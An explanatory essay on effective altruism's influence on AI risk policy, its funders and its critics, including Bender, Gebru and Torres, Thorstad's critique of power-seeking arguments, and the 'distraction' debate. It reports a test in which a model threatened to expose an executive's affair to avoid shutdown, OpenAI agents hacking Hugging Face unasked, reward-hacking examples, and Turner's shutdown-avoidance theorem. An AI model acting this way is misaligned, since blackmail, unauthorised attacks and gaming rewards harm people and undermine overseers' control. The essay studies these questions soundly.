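# Effective altruism and AI safety policy: the criticism that the movement shapes how governments see AI risk

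## What effective altruism is and how it became linked to AI policy

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It first focused on global poverty. Since the mid-2010s, its donors have also paid for much of the research on the dangers of advanced AI, and people with ties to it have taken jobs in AI companies, testing bodies and government. Critics who agree on little else, including the linguist Emily Bender and members of the Trump administration, say the movement's ideas led governments to treat speculative catastrophe as a central risk of AI. That accusation combines several claims that need different evidence, and judging any of them requires some knowledge of what the movement's members believe and who funds whom.

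### From poverty to the far future

An explainer by the news agency AFP, published in The Standard in October 2026, traces the movement to a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer reasoned that if it is right to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. His argument gives a reason to donate but no way to choose between charities. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which assesses charities by what their work achieves, whereas the usual evaluations had looked at overheads and executive pay. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

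Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It extends Singer's point about distance from space to time. MacAskill coined the word in 2017, but the best-known early statement of the view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom calculated that settling the nearby galaxies one second sooner would add more than 10^29 human lives. Extinction would prevent all future lives, so he concluded that a utilitarian should care less about settling space quickly than about reducing existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

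Two critics think the usual history has the order wrong. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues that longtermism came before effective altruism and grew out of Californian circles that hoped to transcend human limits through technology. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, goes further and calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for those hopes. The dates partly support this history, since Bostrom's paper is six years older than Giving What We Can, and Crary notes that Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006. But an early interest in AI does not show that the poverty work was a front, and the movement's funding is some evidence that it was not. Forbes India's *Change agents*, a profile of the movement's two largest donors, reports that the biggest share of their giving, over $4 billion by late 2025, had gone to global health.

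### How the reasoning arrives at AI

The movement's grantmakers commonly choose causes by scale (how large the problem is), tractability (how far extra effort would get) and neglectedness (how little others are doing about it). In the usual formal version these are factors whose units cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

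The terms on the right stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. A huge problem can still score badly if governments already spend billions on it, because another million dollars barely increases total spending.

AI scored well on neglectedness for years, when a handful of private donors supported the few people working on its dangers. Its tractability was always in doubt. The argument for its scale includes future people. Suppose, for illustration, that ten trillion people could live if humanity survives, and that a $1 billion research programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is 10^13 × 10^-6, or ten million lives, at $100 each. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for several thousand dollars. On these numbers, AI safety would save many more lives per dollar than malaria nets, and would still save more if the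 ten trillion figure were ten times too high.

But nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, and there is no obvious way to do so. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly account of the field, point out that an extinction happens once or not at all, so funders get no feedback and rely on indicators derived from their own strategic views. Crary objects on moral grounds. Longtermists add up total wellbeing, and by that measure a vast population whose lives are barely tolerable can outrank a smaller one living well, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. She thinks the same arithmetic excuses harm to people alive now.

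The case for prioritizing AI risk does not depend on counting future people, though. A one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive amounts to eight million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts that probability has enough reason to worry even if they reject longtermism, while counting future generations will not persuade someone who thinks the probability is zero. Most of the disagreement over policy stems from disagreement about how likely such a catastrophe is.

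### The rationalists

Much of the argument about AI came from a neighbouring community, the rationalists, who are interested in how to reason well and gathered online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his forum LessWrong. In 2000, Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to help create human-level AI sooner. According to Campos and Schiff, its focus shifted in 2005 to the danger that such a system might destroy humanity. Many effective altruists later took up this concern.

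The two groups share members, vocabulary and an interest in probabilities, but they have disagreed on substance. MIRI's researchers expected AI to improve suddenly and thought that aligning it with human values was extremely hard. From about 2015, a group associated with Karnofsky and the researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei expected gradual progress and tractable problems, so they thought it made sense to work inside AI companies and learn by experiment. Yudkowsky wants AI development stopped, while Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI developer. Quoting Yudkowsky therefore doesn't show what an EA-funded official believes.

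### Who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Karnofsky began the organisation's AI programme around 2016, and by 2023 it had granted $330 million. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in the programme's first seven years combined. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

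Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where invited evaluators recommend grants and Tallinn makes the final adjustments. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows yearly totals rising from about $2 million in 2019 to about $42 million in 2023, then falling to about $24 million in 2024. The 2025 round was $34.3 million, and the fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* gives a total to date of about $150 million for more than 300 projects.

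The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants, according to its *Finances*. Its money comes largely from a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Crary puts the gift at $650 million, while InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts it at $665.8 million.

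All this weakens the neglectedness argument, at least for technical research. In the Forbes profile, Tuna responds by comparing safety spending with the "hundreds of billions of dollars" that companies put into making AI more capable. The same boom has enriched the donors. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic and in DeepMind, now part of Google. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's fortunes still depend heavily on AI. More donations may come from Anthropic itself, which had gone public by late November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say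 they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued at $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation that February. People who use money made from AI to warn about AI have odd incentives, which critics on either side can use against them.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a while another large donor. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and two of the movement's co-founders led his FTX Future Fund. When the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund closed, leaving grantees without money they had counted on and the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The damage to the movement's reputation has outlasted the funding shortfall. Tuna now prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label", and Amodei says he is not part of the movement.

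### Ethics and safety

Researchers who study what can go wrong with AI fall into two main camps that often dislike each other. People in AI ethics study present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour, opaque decisions and environmental damage. They come from philosophy, law, sociology and computer science. People in AI safety, a field built with EA money, study whether increasingly capable systems will stay under control and whether someone could use them for mass harm, such as a biological or cyber attack.

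Campos and Schiff warn that this division misdescribes many individuals, since researchers in both camps worry about privacy, manipulation, misinformation and job losses. Crary draws the line more sharply, saying that safety, as its most worried advocates use the word, excludes ethics altogether. The exclusion is not total at Tallinn's fund, which ran a separate track for fairness in 2025. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University. But the fairness evaluators accounted for $1.8 million of the $34.3 million, about 5 percent and less than the fund had planned.

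### Five kinds of association

Reports that someone "has ties to effective altruism" can mean different things. The strongest tie is self-declared membership, as when Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a 2019 blog post entitled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Employment at an EA organisation is a weaker tie. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so it sets his priorities at work, but he may or may not share its philosophy. Grantees have a looser tie still. The Cornell laboratory and MIRI, for which $1.6 million was recommended in the same round, have little in common beyond the donor. Transformer, which reports on this subject, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

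Personal ties are even weaker evidence. Daniela Amodei, another Anthropic co-founder, is married to Karnofsky, who was once her brother Dario's roommate. Agreement with effective altruists is not a sign of membership. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who spent decades on neural networks, left Google in 2023 citing the risks of AI, a concern many effective altruists share.

People do not always fit one category. Dario Amodei disowns the label but has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, so his denial does not fully settle whether he is linked to the movement. The categories are meant to have reporters state which fact they have established.

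The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a student newspaper investigation from autumn 2026, treats forum accounts, grants, past jobs, marriages and a former relationship all as membership of one network. It accuses that network of a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI down. It notes that a newspaper interview with a departing Anthropic researcher appeared 18 minutes before his public resignation, which suggests that the timing was arranged but does not show that a movement arranged it. The investigation also states that Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, whereas the institute lists him as one of five directors. The institute also says that Buterin, by far its largest donor, has no role in its decisions.

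Merging the categories also makes it harder to identify the cases where a tie to effective altruism changed a decision, and the problem gets worse as budgets grow. When one funder supports most of a field, a method that counts its grantees as effective altruists will count nearly everyone in it.

### Four claims

The staffing claim is that people and money from effective altruism are present in AI policy. Anyone making this claim can establish it with grant databases, employment records and financial disclosures, as long as they specify what kind of tie they mean.

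The influence claim, that this presence changed what governments treat as AI risk, is much harder to show because it requires a comparison with what officials would have done anyway. Effective altruists face the same problem in judging their own grants. People in the field still dispute whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI sped up AI or whether OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. Similarly, a minister who started to talk about extinction in 2023 might have been responding to the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier or to Hinton's resignation that spring. Good evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after a particular adviser arrived, or a difference between two similar governments of which only one had such advisers. An organisation's own claims of influence are poor evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), its leaders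 call the European Union's AI law a milestone "that we helped shape", but they were writing to supporters, who would welcome such a claim. Some rival explanations are also hard to separate from the movement. The one-sentence statement on extinction that many leading researchers signed in 2023 might explain officials' concern, but the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, has itself received money from Tallinn.

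The fantasy claim is that the risks the movement promotes are speculation without scientific basis. Tests of AI systems, incidents and the quality of the arguments bear on this claim, but funding and friendships don't. Crary, for instance, doubted in April 2026 that language models would become "agentic", by which she means able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Three months later, a group of OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. She may still be right in her philosophical sense of the word, since agents might coordinate an attack without reflecting on anything. But her doubt is now a much weaker reason for governments to discount the danger, although a hack is far less severe than extinction.

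The distraction claim is that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms. It can be true even if the catastrophic risks are real, but it is false if governments do more about both. Evidence for it would have to show that work on catastrophic risks displaced work on present harms, for example through a budget cut, a reassigned team, or a bill on discrimination dropped to make room. Campos and Schiff observe that government strategies on AI overwhelmingly include large sections on ethics. This is evidence against the crudest version of the claim, though writing a section of a strategy costs a government far less than employing an inspector.

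## Why Emily Bender and her allies reject talk of AI extinction

Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, is probably the best-known academic to dismiss stories about AI seizing control as fantasy. She argues that language models produce text without understanding it, and that a system that understands nothing has no aims of its own. She adds that such stories make AI companies' products look more impressive, hide who is responsible for the harm those products do, and come from a wealthy longtermist milieu. Bender and her co-authors developed this case between 2020 and 2026, and they argued the early parts much more carefully than the later ones.

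### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. They use "language model" for any system that learns only by predicting strings of text. Such a system is trained on expressions without the intents behind them, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

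Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus who has never seen anything on land, but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then he cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. He manages small talk, which requires only coherent text. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, he doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but replying "Cool idea, great job!" will probably satisfy her. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, he has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They think the octopus fooled the woman for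 as long as he did because she assumed that anyone who writes English means something by it, and supplied the meaning herself.

The paper won a prize at the field's main conference and, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts, set off a lively dispute. Its thesis is narrower than many of Bender's later remarks suggest. Bender and Koller concede that a system might learn some meaning if its training includes something besides text, such as photographs matched with the words. They say much the same of code that comes with unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Developers now train leading models on images, on human ratings of answers and on whether code runs. So even if the 2020 argument is sound, it settles little about whether the systems of 2026 understand anything.

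The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper that Bender wrote with the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major. They described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They raised practical concerns about the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in text taken from the web, and readers who assume that someone means what a model's fluent output says. The paper is not about extinction or effective altruism. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over it and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

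### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023, Bender extended her argument about language to longtermism. The Future of Life Institute had published a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, citing "Stochastic Parrots" in support. Bender and her three co-authors replied three days later in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". They wrote that such language leads people to imagine someone behind the text and so trust ChatGPT uncritically, and that it assigns agency to a product when accountability belongs to the people who built it.

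Bender and her allies listed harms that the letter had ignored, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted a say for people already affected, such as migrants at "digital border walls" and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

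The statement does not mention effective altruism. It calls longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and describes the institute as a longtermist organisation, broadly aligned with a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people. This is a fair account of where the letter came from, but it doesn't fully explain why people signed. More than 2,000 people had signed by then, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Bender and her co-authors said they were dismayed by how many of them were computing professionals. Whether or not the concern began with longtermists, it had evidently spread well beyond them.

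Donors' influence is also hard to judge. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth more than 150 times the Musk Foundation's donation of about $4.2 million. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor that year. Because Elon Musk had signed the letter, that figure alone seemed to suggest that he had paid for a position he wanted.

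### Fear as advertising

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, treat "doomers" and "boosters" as holding two versions of the same view, because both assume that enormously powerful machines are coming. In remarks to the BBC, reproduced in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender applied this point to AI companies, calling their warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that directs attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour. In 2024 she had raised a related worry about NIST, the US standards agency.

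A company that says its product might destroy humanity is also saying that the product is powerful, which investors may like to hear. That is a good reason to discount the company's word, but it doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell say the same, as Hinton has since leaving Google. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) discuss a panel on extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted the week before. Hanna says that Hinton and Bengio have "gotten lost in the sauce", while Bender suggests that Sanders enjoys the idea of being a hero who saves humanity. These are guesses about motives, and critics could make them just as easily if the danger were real.

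Maréchal, a technology policy researcher and the episode's guest, makes a better point about responsibility. She observes that nobody talks about nuclear weapons as if the bombs made the decisions. People build them and decide how to use them, and she thinks talk of a future superintelligence draws attention away from the people who do the same with AI. A law that treated an AI system as the culprit would indeed benefit its manufacturer. But who is to blame for a harm is a separate question from how likely it is. Engineers still need to know beforehand whether a dam will hold, even though its owner is liable if it bursts.

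### Does danger require understanding?

On Sanders's panel, the AI researcher David Krueger said that fears about losing control concern AI agents, not chatbots. Agents are language models connected to other software so that they can act as well as write. Bender responded that an agent is a "synthetic text extruding machine" hooked up to other software, and that it therefore takes "random actions".

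Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had told Sanders about a test in which a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down, found evidence of his affair in the company's email, and threatened to expose him. Bender said that Anthropic had been writing "interactive fiction" with its model Claude, and that the output was a sequence of words matching the story. "Fiction" is a reasonable description of a staged test, but the same words would be a real threat if they came from a system with access to a real email account. The danger depends on what the system can access and how it behaves, whether or not the people in the test were real.

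Bender's own work supports separating competence from understanding. In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller consider translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no paired examples. If such systems became as accurate as those trained on paired examples, they write, one might have to conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. By the same reasoning, a system might write malicious code without understanding it. On the podcast, Bender objects to the idea that the most intelligent species always dominates, saying there are "plenty of viruses and bacteria that can take us out". This is a good reply to Tegmark, who had compared humanity's future to that of animals in a zoo. But Bender also concedes here that something can kill people without understanding anything, which removes the main support for arguing that AI is not dangerous because it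 lacks understanding.

Her doubts about what agents can do are more convincing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just estimated at least a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Part of his evidence was SWE-bench, a test of software repair on which the best score had risen from 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent. Hanna replied that a high score on such a test does not establish competence at real work, and Bender said the answers may have been in the secret training data. Their objections had merit, since OpenAI had found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training and had said in February of that year that the main version of the benchmark was no longer a useful measure.

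OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face two months after the podcast, and that attack is harder to dismiss. "Random actions" describes it poorly, and the objection about benchmarks does not apply because the victim was a real company. The attack shows that agents can carry out a long series of harmful steps that nobody asked for, but not that they understood what they were doing, in Bender and Koller's sense, or that they wanted to survive. Bender's account of responsibility still holds, because people at OpenAI built the agents, gave them their tools and failed to contain them.

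### Gebru, Torres and the charge of eugenics

Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, published in *Wired* in November 2022, weeks after FTX collapsed, is the group's most direct attack on the movement. Gebru argued that effective altruism's wealthy backers had funded a research agenda that was meant to save humanity from a hypothetical machine but produced harmful systems in the process. Her evidence included the money these donors had put into AI companies, and the grant to OpenAI and the early stakes in Anthropic support this point. But showing that the movement sped up AI is little evidence of whether officials would have ignored extinction without effective altruists around them.

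Maréchal says on the podcast that effective altruists are spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and that this helps explain why progressives in Washington see them as allies against the technology industry. She gives no figures. Bender adds that anyone who followed the money would see that neither side represents most people. When Sanders complained that the Senate had held no serious discussion of extinction, Bender recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had devoted one of his nine AI forums to it. That is evidence that the subject had reached the Senate, though the other eight were about other things.

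In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres named the movement TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres's *TESCREAL* dates it to the early 1990s, with older roots in Russian cosmism and eugenics. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) descend from Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes therefore remain widespread among the people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. Their target, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, is the people who set the race's goals and fund it, not everyone who works on AI.

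The link to eugenics runs mainly through transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans with technology. Globaia dates the word to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, used it as the title of an essay. Several more steps connect Huxley to effective altruism, and Crary (2026) dates the last of them in *doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study the risks of AGI. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a post in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill chose it as a name. By 2009 Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs.

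These dates show that the people knew each other and read each other's work early on. Crary infers that Ord "would have been aware" of the rationalists' ambition to control AI, and he probably was. None of this shows that effective altruists inherited an attitude to race or disability from Huxley through a blog. That claim would need evidence about what the people who now set the movement's priorities believe and do.

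Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, published a rebuttal by the writer Ozy Brennan, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism, which would make two of the label's seven ideologies almost the same, and notes that Torres is a former longtermist who came to see the ideology as deeply harmful. A bigger problem for policy is that the label covers people who want opposite things from governments. Torres answers that effective altruists and the accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible have "more or less identical" visions of the future. They may, but a minister deciding this year whether to regulate AI companies can't infer either group's position from their shared hope of colonising space.

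Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they believe nobody can build a safe system whose applications are undefined. Engineers can test whether a bridge will carry its specified load, but a machine that is supposed to do everything has no such specification. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with a limited, well-defined purpose. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar position on scientific grounds, calling for specific goals, several competing approaches and the involvement of more disciplines. Many people in AI safety would accept the engineering point but draw a more alarming conclusion from it, since companies are building the untestable machine anyway.

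### What an idea's origin can tell us

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed off and saw a snake seize its own tail. His dream isn't evidence for or against the structure, so chemists would be foolish to reject it on that basis. Similarly, AI could still be dangerous even if every longtermist had taken up AI risk out of a wish to live forever in a computer.

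The origin of a claim does matter to someone relying on testimony. Most ministers cannot check an argument about machine learning and have to decide whom to believe. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI poses a serious threat, and then hears a warning from an independent expert who would give it 80 percent of the time if the threat were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. The warning is four times as likely if the threat is real, so the minister's estimate should rise to 50 percent. If the warning came instead from a committed advocate, who would give it 95 percent of the time if the threat were real and 90 percent of the time if it weren't, the estimate should rise only to about 21 percent.

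A critic who exposes an advocate's motives can therefore cancel most of the warning's effect, but that only brings the minister's estimate back to roughly 20 percent. Lowering it further takes evidence about AI. Bender's remarks about money and ideology are a reason to give less weight to what effective altruists say, but they don't support the claim that AI extinction is a fantasy.

The number of scientists who hold a view also counts for less when their views share an origin. Sanders appealed to what "many scientists" believe, and Bender asked about all the scientists who think it is nonsense. Ten researchers who took the argument from the same book and owe their jobs to the same donor provide weaker evidence than ten who reached it independently. This is a serious problem in a field where one funder dominates. It doesn't affect evidence that others can inspect, such as the records of a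 cyber attack, which are the same whoever pays the investigator. Critics have interests too. Torres has broken with a former community, and Bender and Hanna are selling a book.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, examines Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which included failing to reach technological maturity and failing to spread beyond Earth. Grba points out that this definition would put a fair and sustainable society that stopped developing new technology in the same category as nuclear holocaust. An official who borrows the term may therefore also borrow a view about what humanity is for. Officials can avoid this by saying "extinction" when they mean extinction.

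Grba is less successful against the argument that AI might seize power. He says there is no reason to expect software with a predefined goal to adopt domination as its "ultimate purpose", but Bostrom's argument does not require this. Bostrom thinks power would be useful to a machine as a means to almost any purpose, including a harmless one.

### Thorstad's objection to the argument itself

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges that argument directly in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He starts from a version by Joe Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI agents and there will be strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith also argues that agents that share human goals will be much harder to build than agents that do not but still look attractive to use. In his argument, some of the agents that do not share human goals will seek power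 over people, this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, and that will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad examines the reasons for expecting AI to seek power. The usual reason is "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things, including power, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad argues that people often confuse this with the claim that agents will pursue those things. Power might help an agent achieve its goals, but the agent won't necessarily pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The argument for extinction requires a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far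 that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

One defence of this claim is that developers will give AI systems the wrong goals by accident. There are many small examples. One agent was rewarded when it could see no unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks the claim that they would lead to catastrophe needs an argument. A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is technically misaligned but threatens no one. He also thinks that language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

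The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues imagined an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, and defined the power it has in a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V*(s, γ) is the most total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E takes the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has power when it is in a good position to get whatever it turns out to want.

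Turner and colleagues proved that states offering more options tend to give an agent more power, and that moving towards them tends to be the best choice. In a simplified case, a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so in the other four the agent does better by staying on. Since shutting down leaves no options, most possible reward functions favour avoiding it.

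Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would accumulate resources in ways that harm everyone else. He then suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the room, so by the same theorem most reward functions now favour going there. Either the danger is remarkably easy to remove, or a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

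I think his last objection is the most damaging, because it applies to any argument of this type. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do if someone shuffled them matters only if training resembles a shuffle. Developers select for systems that do roughly what customers want, rather than handing out rewards at random, so someone who expects catastrophe has to explain why that process would so often go disastrously wrong.

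Thorstad claims in his paper to have shown that the leading arguments fail, but their conclusion could still be true. His exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence, since a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it when it is acting instead of answering questions. He expects the range of such errors to narrow as systems become more capable, but the attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against that.

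Thorstad and Bender cannot both be entirely right. Thorstad is reassured because he thinks language models understand people well enough not to take a careless instruction literally. If Bender is right that they understand nothing, that reassurance disappears, and a model with access to a company's servers becomes more worrying. Their arguments also largely fail to address deliberate misuse. A person who uses a model to plan a cyber attack supplies the intention, so the model can help without understanding anything or desiring power.

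## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Bender says that warnings about powerful AI direct attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour, which is a claim about cause and effect. The claim became prominent in 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The journal article *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that line. For the claim to be true, present harms must get less attention than they would have if nobody had talked about extinction. Showing that extinction gets more attention than it deserves is not enough, because the extra attention might not have been taken from present harms.

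Talk of extinction could draw attention from present harms in several ways. People who read about extinction might worry less about discrimination. The topic could also take up editors' space, funders' budgets, officials' time and legislatures' capacity to pass bills, all of which are limited. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between the ethics and safety camps, reports the ethicists' complaint that the safety camp distracts regulators, academics and funders, and adds that people in AI safety sometimes deny that any imbalance exists. Each effect needs its own evidence, since talk of extinction could leave the public's worries unchanged and still take over a ministry's agenda. Only the effect on public concern has been properly tested in experiments.

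### The premises of the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews in which critics had made it. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
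- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future systems.

Another premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does now. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Executives are prominent in the debate, but executives in other industries have also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco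 and energy companies did. There is also little evidence that AI companies consistently talk about the future. Google's chief executive, for example, publicly called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and took it offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud.

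They also doubt the further premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They still allow for "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about current systems might want developers to remove bias from training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover might think this achieves nothing. Overall, they judge the claims behind the argument "largely unsupported".

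That verdict is fair to the four effects, but it doesn't answer a simpler version of the argument. If a regulator spends an afternoon on a report about extinction that she would otherwise have spent on a discrimination complaint, the complaint gets less attention, whatever happens to investment or the influence of executives. The Newsom example is also weaker than it looks, because a vetoed bill still takes up the time of the people who drafted and debated it. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the answer, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

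### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples for ideology and gender. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on existential threats, one on immediate harms and one on AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the reading material would differ in subject but not in tone.

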